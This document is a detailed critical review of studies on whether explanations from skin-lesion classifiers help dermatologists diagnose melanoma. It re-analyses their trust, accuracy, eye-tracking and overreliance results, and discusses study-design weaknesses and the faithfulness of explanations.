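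The increases are also less certain than their P values suggest. The tests treated 1,714 ratings as separate observations, although they came from only 116 clinicians, and ratings from the same clinician tend to be similar. The effect is visible in the preprint's table, where the confidence interval for average confidence is about 0.5 points wide in phase 1 but less than 0.2 points wide in phases 2 and 3, probably because the researchers averaged over clinicians in phase 1 and over individual ratings in the later phases. An analysis that accounted for repeated ratings may well still find the increases, but the published tests don't establish them.

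Chanda and colleagues conclude that the study highlights dermatologists' willingness to adopt such systems. They reason that people tend to follow advice from a system they trust, so more trust should lead to more use. That is a reasonable guess, but the clinicians rated their trust in individual diagnoses and did not choose between the two systems or decide whether to use either at work.

### The fixed order of the phases

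The study compared clinicians with themselves on the same lesions, which controls for the large differences in skill between clinicians and in difficulty between lesions. It assigned lesions to clinicians at random, but every clinician went through the phases in the same order, and no group continued with plain AI support in phase 3. The effect of the explanations therefore can't be separated from anything else that changed between November and December.

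One such change is practice. By phase 3, most clinicians were seeing each lesion for the third time and the classifier's diagnosis of it for the second. They had studied the lesions closely in phase 1 to outline the criteria on them. Two weeks is long enough to forget an ordinary mole, but perhaps not a striking one. They had also had time to get used to the classifier, which might have raised their trust in it even without explanations.

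The clinicians may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Phase 3 came with a video on how to interpret the explanations, so it was obvious what was new. A clinician who thinks explanations are supposed to inspire trust may give a rating of 8 instead of 7. In their 2025 paper, Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that personal biases and a wish to meet expectations can influence self-reported confidence and trust, and they give this as a reason to measure eye movements instead.

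*Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups* uses a simulation to show why a control group matters. Scores in two groups of 30 people both rise by an average of half a point, for reasons unrelated to their treatment. Given the simulation's random variation, a rise of that size would be statistically significant in a single group about three times in four, and anyone who looked only at that group would probably credit the treatment. Comparing the two groups shows that the treatment did nothing, but the 2024 study had no second group for such a comparison.

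The simplest remedy would have been to give half the clinicians plain AI support again in phase 3. If their trust had risen by 0.15 points, compared with 0.23 in the group with explanations, only 0.08 points of the increase could be attributed to the explanations. Reversing the order of phases 2 and 3 for half the clinicians would also help, but the comparison would be less reliable because clinicians who had already seen the explanation for a lesion might remember it when shown the plain diagnosis.

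The fixed order of the phases weakens some results more than others. Practice should make clinicians more accurate, so it can't easily account for the lack of improvement when explanations were added, though boredom with a third round of the same task might. The 6.1-point gain from plain AI support was also measured without a control group, but practice is a less convincing explanation for it, because advice from a classifier with a balanced accuracy of 81% ought to help people who score 66% without it. The fixed order casts the most doubt on the small increases in confidence and trust, because practice and expectation would both raise them.

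### Words, outlines and certainty together

Phase 3 introduced the names of the criteria, the outlines, and the wording about the strength of the evidence together, so Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can attribute the effects only to the combination. If the words "strong evidence" caused most of the rise in trust, for example, a developer could get a similar rise by adding a certainty label to an ordinary classifier, without asking dermatologists to annotate thousands of images.

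A reviewer asked why the researchers had combined the parts of the display. According to their reply in the *Peer Review File*, they had first considered marking regions alone, but rejected this because doctors couldn't tell from a region alone what the classifier had found there. The dermatologists who advised them wanted the name of the pattern, its location and the classifier's certainty. In a survey by the same research group, most of the dermatologists who responded preferred text and images together to the other options. These are good reasons for this design, but preferences don't show which part of a display affects decisions.

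The researchers also replied that they knew of no studies in general computer vision that had settled whether combined explanations work better than single ones. They plan to test the parts separately and say that doing so in 2022 would have gone well beyond the scope of the study. A full test would have needed eight versions of the display, because each of the three parts can be present or absent, and this would have left only about 15 clinicians per version. But a smaller test that removed only the outlines, or only the certainty wording, would have needed just one more group.

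### Photographs instead of patients

Chanda and colleagues also list the artificial setting as a limitation. The clinicians judged photographs on a website, knowing that their answers would not affect any patient. Half of the lesions were melanomas, compared with about 22% of those used to train the classifier, and the only possible diagnoses were melanoma and nevus. A dermatologist in a clinic sees a much smaller share of melanomas and has to consider many other conditions. A habit of accepting melanoma warnings would cause more false alarms there than it did in the study.

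The photographs came from the same public collection as the classifier's training images, and the researchers caution that the classifier needs extensive testing on images from elsewhere. Even the redesigned 2025 system was less accurate on images from an outside clinic, so clinicians in another hospital might have received worse advice with equally convincing explanations.

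## The eye-tracking study and other tests of diagnostic accuracy

Between December 2023 and June 2024, Chanda and colleagues again compared AI support with and without explanations. They used the redesigned classifier and recorded where dermatologists looked. Explanations significantly improved the dermatologists' accuracy, but the gain was small, and it conflicts less with the 2024 result than the change from "not significant" to "significant" suggests.

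### Accuracy with and without explanations

The 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 lesions, eight melanomas and eight nevi. They first saw the classifier's diagnosis without an explanation. At least two weeks later they saw the same lesions in the same order, with the classifier's highest-confidence criterion and its outline added. The researchers did not tell them that the lesions were the same. There were three sets of 16 lesions, so the results are based on 48 images. The researchers kept the sets short because dermatologists in a pilot study grew tired after more than 20 images.

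Most participants took part online, where software estimated their gaze from a webcam. Another 25 took part on site and wore a dedicated eye tracker, which is more precise. The paper gives the size of the webcam group as both 50 and 51, but only 51 fits the total.

| Group | Dermatologists | Plain AI support | Explained AI support | Gain in points | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam | 51 | 77.8% | 81.0% | 3.2 | 0.018 |
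| Dedicated device | 25 | 84.0% | 86.3% | 2.3 | 0.31 |
| Both | 76 | 79.9% | 82.7% | 2.8 | 0.013 |

The percentages are balanced accuracies. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 lesions, so one more correct diagnosis raises their score by 6.25 points, and a gain of 2.8 points equals about 0.45 more correct diagnoses per dermatologist. Across 20 dermatologists, that is about nine more correct diagnoses out of 320. Cohen's d, here the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the individual gains, was 0.29, which is conventionally a small effect.

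Only the webcam group's gain was significant, but the two gains differ by less than a point, and the device group was half the size. The device group's 95% confidence interval, calculated from its P value, runs from about two points worse to nearly seven points better, so a group that small could not have confirmed or ruled out an effect of this size. The difference in significance therefore doesn't mean that explanations helped online and failed on site.

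### What the eye movements can show

A fixation is a short pause of the gaze on one point, lasting about 0.3 seconds on average in this study. Chanda and colleagues used the number of fixations as a sign of mental effort. Their gaze data cover 753 readings in each phase, about as many as 47 dermatologists would produce, so the data describe only part of the group. The table gives the average number of fixations per reading, split by whether the dermatologist's diagnosis matched the classifier's.

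| Group | Plain support, agreed | Plain support, disagreed | Explained support, agreed | Explained support, disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam | 8.2 | 13.4 | 9.8 | 17.1 |
| Dedicated device | 19.4 | 24.9 | 22.6 | 28.7 |
| Both | 14.2 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 22.7 |

Dermatologists looked around more when they disagreed with the classifier, in both groups and both phases. The researchers think that disagreement made them examine the lesion more deeply. It may have, but difficult lesions would produce the same pattern anyway, because they take longer to examine and dermatologists are more likely to disagree with the classifier about them. Comparing dermatologists who agreed with the classifier about a lesion to those who disagreed with it about the same lesion would help to separate the two causes.

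The explanations also increased the average number of fixations from 15.0 to 17.5 when the agreed and disagreed readings are combined. At 0.3 seconds each, that is less than a second of extra looking per lesion. Some of that time must have gone to reading the words and inspecting the outline that the explanations added to the display. The study aimed partly to find out whether dermatologists use or ignore explanations, but these counts don't separate looks at the explanation from looks at the lesion.

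*Explainable artificial intelligence increases the accuracy and endurance of dermatologists*, a press release on the study from Gesundheitsindustrie BW, goes beyond the data in saying that participants showed "significantly less fatigue" and needed less effort for challenging cases when they had explanations. The researchers did not measure fatigue, and the average number of fixations went up.

The claim about challenging cases probably comes from a correlation. Chanda and colleagues scored a lesion as difficult if the dermatologists disagreed about it. With plain support, difficult lesions drew slightly more fixations (a correlation of 0.14), while with explanations the correlation was close to zero (0.01). But a correlation can also shrink because people look longer at easy lesions, rather than less at hard ones. The correlation also persisted within each group, falling from 0.24 to 0.13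 in the webcam group and rising from 0.11 to 0.13 in the device group. The pooled figure is unreliable because the device recorded about twice as many fixations as the webcams, so any difference in difficulty scores between the two groups would distort it. In the paper itself, the researchers write that explanations did not reduce the mental load but perhaps redirected it.

Even a real fall in fixations would be hard to interpret. In the device group, more experienced dermatologists tended to make fewer fixations (the correlation between experience and fixations was −0.78 with plain support and −0.61 with explanations). Chanda and colleagues cite an earlier eye-tracking study, without AI, in which experts also made fewer fixations and were faster and more accurate. A low count may therefore reflect skill, while a high count may reflect confusion, interest or care. The researchers acknowledge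 that eye tracking records where people look but not why, and suggest asking dermatologists to think aloud in future studies.

### Reconciling 2024 and 2025

Chanda and colleagues offer three reasons why explanations raised accuracy significantly in the 2025 study but not in the 2024 study. The dermatologists in the later study only had to diagnose, while those in the earlier one also rated their confidence and trust. The later classifier was more accurate on its own test images. The later display also showed one criterion instead of a list that may have confused people.

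The third reason seems the most promising, because it concerns the explanation itself. The ratings in 2024 accompanied both plain and explained support, so they could account for the smaller gain only if they interfered with the explanations in particular. A better classifier should also help dermatologists in both phases. It probably contributed to their higher accuracy with plain support (79.9% against 72.3%), but that doesn't account for the larger gain from adding explanations. It could contribute to that gain indirectly if explanations persuade people to follow the classifier, since a better classifier is right more often. Experiments could test each of these ideas, for example by giving half the dermatologists the long list and half the single criterion.

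There may also be little difference between the two studies to explain. The table compares them and gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published P values, for the gains.

| Result | 2024 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 116 | 76 |
| Gain from explanations, in points | 0.9 (−1.0 to 2.8) | 2.8 (0.6 to 5.0) |
| Improved | 52 | 34 |
| Got worse | 34 | 20 |
| Stayed the same | 30 | 22 |
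| Improved, as a share of those who changed | 60% | 63% |

Among clinicians whose accuracy changed, almost the same share improved in both studies. If explanations had no effect and nothing else differed between the phases, each of these clinicians would be as likely to improve as to get worse. A split at least as uneven as the observed one would then occur by chance about 8% of the time in the 2025 study and about 7% of the time in the 2024 study. This test is cruder because it ignores how much each clinician's accuracy changed, but by this measure the "null" result is no weaker than the "positive" one.

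The studies differ more in the size of the changes. In the 2025 study, 14 more dermatologists improved than got worse, and the group made about 34 extra correct diagnoses. In the 2024 study, 18 more clinicians improved than got worse, but the group made only about 15 extra correct diagnoses.

That difference could easily be chance. The gains differ by 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from about one point in favour of the earlier study to almost five points in favour of the later one. Averaging the two gains, with more weight on the more precise estimate, gives about 1.7 points (0.3 to 3.1), or one more correct diagnosis for every 60 lesions. This average is rough because the studies used different displays and probably shared some participants. More than a dozen people are listed as collaborators on both papers, a credit the researchers offered to participants.

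The studies differ on who benefits from explanations. In the 2024 study, clinicians who used dermoscopy more gained slightly more. In the 2025 study, the correlation between experience and gain was −0.08, which is effectively none. But the 2025 study measured experience by years as a dermatologist, which may not reflect how much someone uses dermoscopy.

### Practice could account for the 2025 gain

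In the 2025 study, as in the 2024 study, everyone received plain support first and there was no control group. Practice could therefore explain the rise in accuracy, especially since the average gain was less than half a correctly diagnosed lesion per person.

Practice may help explain the difference between the studies. Most clinicians in the 2024 study had already seen each lesion twice before they saw the explanations, while those in the 2025 study had seen it once. If people learn most from the first repetition, the 2025 comparison would include more of the benefit of practice.

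Chanda and colleagues doubt that the first reading influenced the second, because radiology studies have found that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. The average gap of three weeks also makes detailed memories less likely. But a dermatologist could improve without remembering any lesion, by getting used to the software and the kind of images. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have been more diligent in one phase than in the other.

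### A larger gain from a second opinion

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, re-analysed the 2024 data along with nine other datasets on human decisions with AI. They too found that the melanoma readers did no better with explained advice than with plain advice. They then used the recorded diagnoses to simulate a different procedure, in which a dermatologist and the classifier judge the lesion independently. If they disagree, a second dermatologist who has not seen the classifier's advice decides.

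For the 2024 lesions, this procedure raised accuracy by 3 percentage points, more than the explanations did. It needs no annotated criteria, but it needs more dermatologists. Across the ten datasets, between 22% and 49% of cases required a second person. The result comes from a simulation, so it doesn't account for how doctors would behave if they knew that a colleague might make the final decision.

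### Explanations by example

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) was the largest dermoscopy study with any form of explanation before 2024. Its 302 participants came from 41 countries, and just over half were board-certified dermatologists. They chose among seven diagnoses, first unaided and then with one of several kinds of support. One kind listed the classifier's probability for each diagnosis. Another showed similar images with known diagnoses, a common way to explain a classifier by example.

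The probabilities raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%, but the similar images did not improve it. Participants took an average of 16.5 seconds per lesion with the similar images and 4.6 seconds with the probabilities. They enlarged few of the images at first, and fewer as the test went on. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that the format was too much work, because participants had to infer a diagnosis from resemblances.

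This is evidence against one awkward format, but it is little evidence about explanations that name criteria. The similar images also replaced the probabilities, so the study did not test whether an explanation adds anything to a diagnosis. Later researchers have tried to improve the matching. *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* (2023) reports an increase in retrieval accuracy from 77% to 84%, but this measures the software's matches, not the doctors' diagnoses.

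Tschandl and colleagues got their most encouraging result by using heatmaps to teach. Grad-CAM highlighted the surrounding skin unusually strongly when their network diagnosed pigmented actinic keratoses, which are precancerous patches caused by sun exposure. The researchers suspected that the network was detecting sun damage, which people tend to miss because they concentrate on the lesion. After they taught medical students to look for it, the students' correct diagnoses of these patches rose from 32.5% to 47.3%. Practice may have contributed, and students have more to learn than dermatologists. Still, the gain was far larger than any from explanations in the melanoma studies, and the students could use what they learned without a classifier.

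Metta, Beretta and colleagues (2023) tested another kind of example in *Improving trust and confidence in medical skin lesion diagnosis*. Their software generates artificial pictures of lesions. The classifier gives some of these, called exemplars, the same diagnosis as the real lesion, and gives others, called counter-exemplars, a different one. The 156 people in their survey included members of the public, and only 27% had studied medicine or dermatology.

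For each of up to ten lesions, participants first chose between two diagnoses with the pictures as a guide. They were right 82% of the time overall, and those with medical training were right 91% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, but nobody attempted the task without the pictures, so the study can't show how much the pictures helped. A person who knew nothing about skin could have done fairly well by choosing the diagnosis whose pictures looked most like the lesion.

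Participants then rated their confidence in the classifier's diagnosis from 0 to 100, before and after seeing the explanation. The average rose from 68 to 77. The largest rise, about 22 points, was for the one lesion that the classifier got wrong. Metta and colleagues also found that medical experts were less confident in the diagnoses after this mistake than in those before it, which they interpret as a loss of trust. But there was only one mistake, and the lesions before and after it were different, so the later diagnoses may simply have looked less convincing.

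By comparison, the benefit of AI support without explanations is well established. Allen and colleagues found nine studies that compared dermatologists with and without AI, and accuracy improved with AI in all nine. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), 41 clinicians diagnosed seven kinds of lesion on dermoscopic images, and seeing the model's probabilities raised their accuracy from 69% to 80%. The model alone scored 81%. Because this support is already useful, adding explanations has less room to produce a large effect.

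### Trust and decisions in other kinds of medical imaging

The 2026 review by Ud Din and colleagues covers clinicians' evaluations of explanations across medical imaging. It includes neither of the melanoma studies by Chanda and colleagues, although both would be among its largest. The table shows how many studies directly measured each outcome.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
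|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions or accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

In the reviewed studies, decisions improved almost as reliably as trust did. Some of the 23 positive results may be due to the AI rather than its explanations, because the reviewers accepted comparisons with no AI as well as comparisons with unexplained AI.

One of the reviewers' own examples of a positive result has this problem. Thirty-five neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on MRI scans, and their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 88.5% with AI and heatmaps. With the AI's answer alone, it was 87.7%, and the further 0.8 points from adding heatmaps were not significant. Most of the gain in the 2024 melanoma study also came from the AI's diagnosis alone.

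Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the 51 studies they reviewed as having a low risk of bias, and those eight include some of the least favourable results. In one, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the explanations became more detailed. In another, 45 emergency doctors used heatmaps of chest X-rays during routine care and did not change their diagnoses.

Most of this evidence concerns heatmaps, and explanations that use clinical concepts may do better. The review's most direct comparison comes from two studies of prostate MRI. In one, ten radiologists did not detect lesions more accurately with heatmap-type explanations. In the other, seven radiologists scored scans more accurately when given concept-based explanations. The reviewers see this as a sign that the type of explanation matters, which is a reasonable hypothesis, but the studies had different designs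 and fewer than 20 readers in total.

Developers of newer skin-diagnosis systems often ask dermatologists for their opinions instead of testing how accurately they diagnose with the system. *VL-MedGuide* (2025) had three dermatologists rate its explanations, as did Zheng and colleagues for their report-writing system. Dermatologists can rate explanations highly without diagnosing any better, as the 2024 melanoma results illustrate.

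Studies in real clinics are still scarce, even for AI without explanations. Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, found 11 prospective dermoscopy studies, which enrolled patients and then followed a set plan instead of using old images. AI and dermatologists performed about equally well, but many of the studies had a high risk of bias, particularly in how they selected patients. Chanda and colleagues think a prospective clinical study is also needed to establish conclusively that AI support with explanations is better for diagnosing melanoma than AI support without them.

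## Whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong diagnoses

The accuracy results of the melanoma studies combine two effects. An explanation can lead a doctor to accept a correct diagnosis she would otherwise have rejected, but it can also lead her to accept a wrong one.

Suppose a classifier is right about 81 lesions in every 100. A doctor who accepts all its diagnoses will also get 81 right. If she is less accurate than that on her own, trusting the classifier more in every case will bring her closer to 81, but never above it, and she will stop catching its mistakes. To do better than the classifier, she has to trust it more when it is right and less when it is wrong.

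In the 2024 study, clinicians' trust in the classifier's diagnoses mostly followed whether they agreed with them. Their average trust rating was 7.55 out of 10 when they agreed and 4.8 when they disagreed. The main results don't compare trust in correct and wrong diagnoses. Based on the clinicians' agreement rates, trust would be just 0.4 points higher for correct diagnoses than for wrong ones if it depended only on agreement.

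### How often clinicians accepted the classifier's mistakes

Chanda and colleagues found that clinicians' diagnoses matched the classifier's 77.1% of the time with AI support alone and 79.5% with explanations added. This increase of 2.4 percentage points was significant (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 4.2, P = 0.009). When the classifier was wrong, agreement rose from 63% to 67.9%, but the average increase per clinician, 4.8 points, was not significant (confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9, P = 0.126). The explanations may therefore have made no difference to how often clinicians accepted wrong diagnoses, or they may have led clinicians to accept about 11 more of every 100.

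The interval is wide because the clinicians saw few of the classifier's mistakes. It was wrong about roughly 37 of the 196 lesions, so a typical clinician saw two or three of its errors.

The table shows what these percentages mean for 1,000 diagnoses, if the classifier is right 81% of the time.

| Classifier and clinician | Plain AI support | Explained AI support | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier right, clinician agrees | 651 | 666 | +15 |
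| Classifier right, clinician disagrees | 159 | 144 | −15 |
| Classifier wrong, clinician agrees | 120 | 129 | +9 |
| Classifier wrong, clinician disagrees | 70 | 61 | −9 |
| Clinician's diagnosis correct | 721 | 727 | +6 |

Clinicians agreed with the classifier 24 more times, but this produced only six more correct diagnoses. Fifteen of the extra agreements corrected a clinician's mistake, while the other nine replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. In percentage points:

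gain in accuracy = 2.4 − 2 × (0.19 × 4.8) = 0.6

The part in brackets is the extra agreement with errors, as a share of all diagnoses. It counts twice because each such agreement is included in the 2.4 points and also replaces a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. The result is close to the 0.9-point gain the study measured.

When the classifier gave diagnoses without explanations, the clinicians rejected 159 correct diagnoses and 70 wrong ones. Adding explanations led them to accept a net 9% of those correct diagnoses and 13% of the wrong ones. The explanations were apparently about as persuasive when the classifier was wrong as when it was right.

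The small gain also depends on the classifier's accuracy. The 2025 system was right about 77% of the time on images from an outside clinic. If agreement shifted in the same way at 77% accuracy, the gain would fall to 0.3 points, and at 72% it would disappear.

Even with explanations, the clinicians were right less often (73%) than the classifier alone (81%). By the table's figures, they overruled it in 205 of 1,000 cases and were right in 61 of those (30%). Telling doctors to defer to the classifier more often would improve accuracy on images like these, but it would remove a safeguard if the classifier did worse on a hospital's own patients.

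In the main paper of the 2025 study, Chanda and colleagues don't report how often dermatologists accepted wrong diagnoses, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. The 25 dermatologists who wore an eye tracker made 400 diagnoses in each phase. Their agreement with the classifier rose from 342 diagnoses to 355, and their accuracy rose by 2.3 points, or about nine diagnoses. These figures imply about 11 more agreements with correct diagnoses and two more with wrong ones. That ratio is better than in 2024, but a handful of different answers would change it, and this group's gain in accuracy was not significant.

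Berger and colleagues combined independent judgments by dermatologists and the classifier. They attribute the weakness of AI advice to people's limited ability to tell correct advice from incorrect, and found no consistent improvement in that ability when the advice came with explanations.

### Wrong advice in other experiments

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern for explanations in ordinary language. Participants followed correct AI advice in 69.9% of trials without explanations and 74.6% with them. They overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper counts this as more appropriate reliance, since participants followed correct advice more often with no measurable loss on wrong advice. But it cautions that the result is not evidence that explanations helped anyone distinguish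 correct advice from wrong advice.

Some of the more alarming figures are hard to interpret because they don't separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the wrong advice it accompanies. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. This drop combines the effects of the bad advice and its explanation, so it doesn't show that the explanation made matters worse. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians and found that half trusted false AI diagnoses across all the explanation methods tested. This shows that explanations often fail to expose a mistake, but not how many physicians would have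 trusted the same diagnoses without them.

Expertise may help people reject wrong advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin diagnosis in which Xu and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation, including some written by language models. With these explanations, lay participants showed more automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer uncritically, while experienced physicians were more resistant to wrong advice. However, in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) report that language models made doctors more accurate but also led them to rely on wrong advice.

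### What clinicians did with the classifier's stated certainty

A system could help doctors reject its mistakes by showing when it is unsure. Chanda and colleagues counted the 2024 system as certain about a lesion if it reported "strong evidence" (a score above 0.7) of at least one criterion.

The explanations' wording had no visible effect on clinicians' trust, which averaged 6.95 when the classifier was certain and 6.96 when it was not. With plain AI support, which did not indicate certainty, the averages were 6.74 and 6.67.

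The clinicians were slightly more confident in their own diagnoses when the classifier was certain (7.82) than when it was uncertain (7.69; P = 0.039). Chanda and colleagues conclude that the clinicians' confidence was correlated with the certainty the classifier communicated. But the gap was already 0.07 points with plain support, when clinicians couldn't see how certain the classifier was, so showing the certainty can account for only about 0.06 of the 0.13-point difference.

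Ignoring the wording may have been sensible, because it described how certain the system was about the criteria, not the diagnosis. In the earlier example of the mole on a woman's calf, thick lines scored 0.83 and black dots 0.65. The system would count as certain about this lesion, even though its diagnosis of melanoma depended on the dots. It would count as uncertain about a lesion with three melanoma criteria at 0.68 each, even though that diagnosis would still hold if any one of them were removed. Lower trust would have been justified only if the classifier made more mistakes when it was uncertain, and the main paper does not give separate accuracy figures for certain and uncertain cases.

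Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested a more direct signal, the AI's confidence, on 28 health professionals in the United States, most of them radiologists. Their AI labelled breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, and was right 81% of the time. Participants first saw only its diagnosis. In later rounds they also saw the probability of each diagnosis, and then the tumour's location. The researchers defined high confidence as a probability of at least 90%.

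Low confidence scores made the participants more cautious. They took longer to decide than in the round without probabilities, and their trust fell by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and their agreement by 0.19. Rezaeian and colleagues conclude that high scores substantially increased trust and led to overreliance, which reduced accuracy.

The results support this second conclusion much less well. With high confidence, trust rose by 0.10 points (P = 0.169) and agreement by 0.11 (P = 0.121), neither significantly. Accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points, which the paper reports as significant (P = 0.020). But with low confidence, accuracy fell by much more, 8.7 points, and the paper reports that fall as far from significant (P = 0.675).

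Those two results can both be right only if the low-confidence estimate is about 30 times less precise than the high-confidence one. Swapping the two P values would make the estimates almost equally precise, so a misprint seems likely. If the P values were swapped, the significant fall in accuracy occurred when the AI's confidence was low, and the evidence for overreliance disappears. If the sizes of the two falls were swapped instead, high confidence reduced accuracy by 8.7 points, and the evidence is stronger than the researchers claim. The fixed order of the rounds adds further doubt.

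The better-supported finding, that low confidence reduced trust, differs from the melanoma result. Clinicians probably find it easier to act on a percentage attached to a diagnosis than on a phrase about one criterion.

A certainty signal cannot reveal a mistake that the system makes with high certainty. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with an AI that displayed uncertainty scores, and they still agreed with its wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. When the researchers added explanations of the uncertainty, the experts became more confident in correct predictions with low uncertainty and less confident in wrong ones with high uncertainty. The paper reports no such improvement for wrong predictions with low uncertainty.

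### Trust when the system names the doctor's own criteria

In phase 1 of the 2024 study, clinicians chose criteria for each lesion before they saw any AI support. Chanda and colleagues compared these choices with the criteria the system named, in cases where both had reached the same diagnosis. When the diagnosis was melanoma, clinicians tended to trust the system more if the two sets of criteria overlapped more (a rank correlation of 0.23). When the diagnosis was nevus, they tended to trust it slightly less with more overlap (−0.1). The correlation for both diagnoses together was 0.087. These relationships are weak, and even for melanoma, overlap accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the trust rankings.

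Clinicians may have been using overlap between their own observations and the system's as a sensible check. A dermatologist who noted thick lines in an image months earlier, without help, has some reason to think that a system reporting the same lines has analysed the image correctly.

The dermatologists may also have given the system credit for repeating what they already believed. Chanda and colleagues cite research on tasks such as guessing ages from faces, in which people thought a machine was more accurate when its errors resembled human ones. In dermoscopy, a dermatologist and the system may give matching explanations because the same feature led both to the wrong diagnosis. For example, both may diagnose melanoma in a nevus with a thick, uneven network and cite its thick lines.

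The correlation fits either account. Testing whether overlap predicts that the classifier is right would help to separate them. If the lists matched just as well in shared mistakes as in shared correct diagnoses, trusting a match would not help a doctor avoid errors. The published analysis combines shared mistakes and shared correct diagnoses, but the public reader data would allow a comparison.

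Another possibility is that obvious melanomas produce both more overlap and more trust. The researchers tested something close to this by repeating the analysis with trust ratings from phase 2, when clinicians had not yet seen the system's criteria. The correlation was −0.05 and not significant, which suggests that seeing the criteria mattered. However, they report this correlation only for melanomas and nevi together, and the relationship in question was the one for melanoma.

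For nevi, Chanda and colleagues point to the system's frequent use of "melanoma simulator", which many clinicians did not accept as a reason. That could explain why there was no positive correlation, but not why the correlation was slightly negative. Perhaps clinicians who had also chosen "melanoma simulator" thought the mole looked dangerous, and so trusted a diagnosis of nevus less even though their reasons matched the system's perfectly.

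### When the criterion is visible but was not the reason

A dermatologist who checks the criteria in an explanation can reject black dots that are really air bubbles, but she can't tell whether a structure that is present led to the classifier's diagnosis.

A classifier might diagnose melanoma in a nevus with a thick, uneven network because there is a ruler in the photograph, but give thick lines in the upper left as the explanation. A dermatologist who looks carefully would find the lines and become more confident in the wrong diagnosis. Checking more carefully would not help her, because the lines are there. If the explanation had identified the ruler, she would have dismissed the diagnosis at once.

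A faithful explanation would not prevent every such error. If the classifier really had relied on the lines, the dermatologist would have seen the same screen and might have accepted the same wrong diagnosis. A faithful explanation helps most when the classifier's real reason would look absurd to an expert. It would also help her judge how much the classifier's opinion adds to her own. If both opinions rest on the same thick lines, the classifier's agreement gives her little independent evidence.

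Unfaithful explanations can also lead doctors to reject correct diagnoses. A dermatologist may reject the 2025 system's diagnosis after finding that the "black dots" in its explanation are bubbles. But the system does not compute its diagnosis from the criteria, so she has learned little about whether the diagnosis is right.

Neither melanoma study varied how faithful the explanations were. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, using an artificial task with 200 members of the public. Participants saw a wavy line and predicted whether an AI would label it A or B. The answer depended on whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley, and a heatmap was supposed to mark that stretch. The researchers shifted the heatmap to cover all of the right stretch or only part of it. There was no real AI, so they could control exactly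 how correct each explanation was.

Each participant practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it. Guessing would give 50%.

| Heatmap's overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions | Participants who could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The difference between 100% and 85% correct heatmaps was inconclusive, but at 70% and below most participants did little better than guess. Yet 40% and 37% of participants at the two lowest levels agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% when the heatmaps were fully correct. Even with fully correct heatmaps, only 12 of the 23 participants who correctly predicted at least 80% of the labels could describe the rule.

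These results don't transfer directly to dermatologists. Baer and colleagues deliberately chose a task in which prior knowledge was useless, but a dermatologist knows what a pigment network looks like. She could therefore notice when an outline surrounds nothing of interest, but she could also find a reason for the diagnosis in whatever it surrounds. Baer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which incorrect explanations made people less accurate at identifying birds with AI support. Non-experts' accuracy fell the most, which is mildly encouraging for specialists.

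The simulated AI was also never wrong, so the experiment could not test whether people reject bad advice. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the correctness of the AI and of its explanation separately. A melanoma version could show dermatologists correct and wrong diagnoses, each explained with either the criteria the classifier had used or other criteria that were visible in the lesion but that it had not used. If the dermatologists accepted wrong diagnoses equally often with both kinds of explanation, faithfulness would not be helping them catch mistakes.
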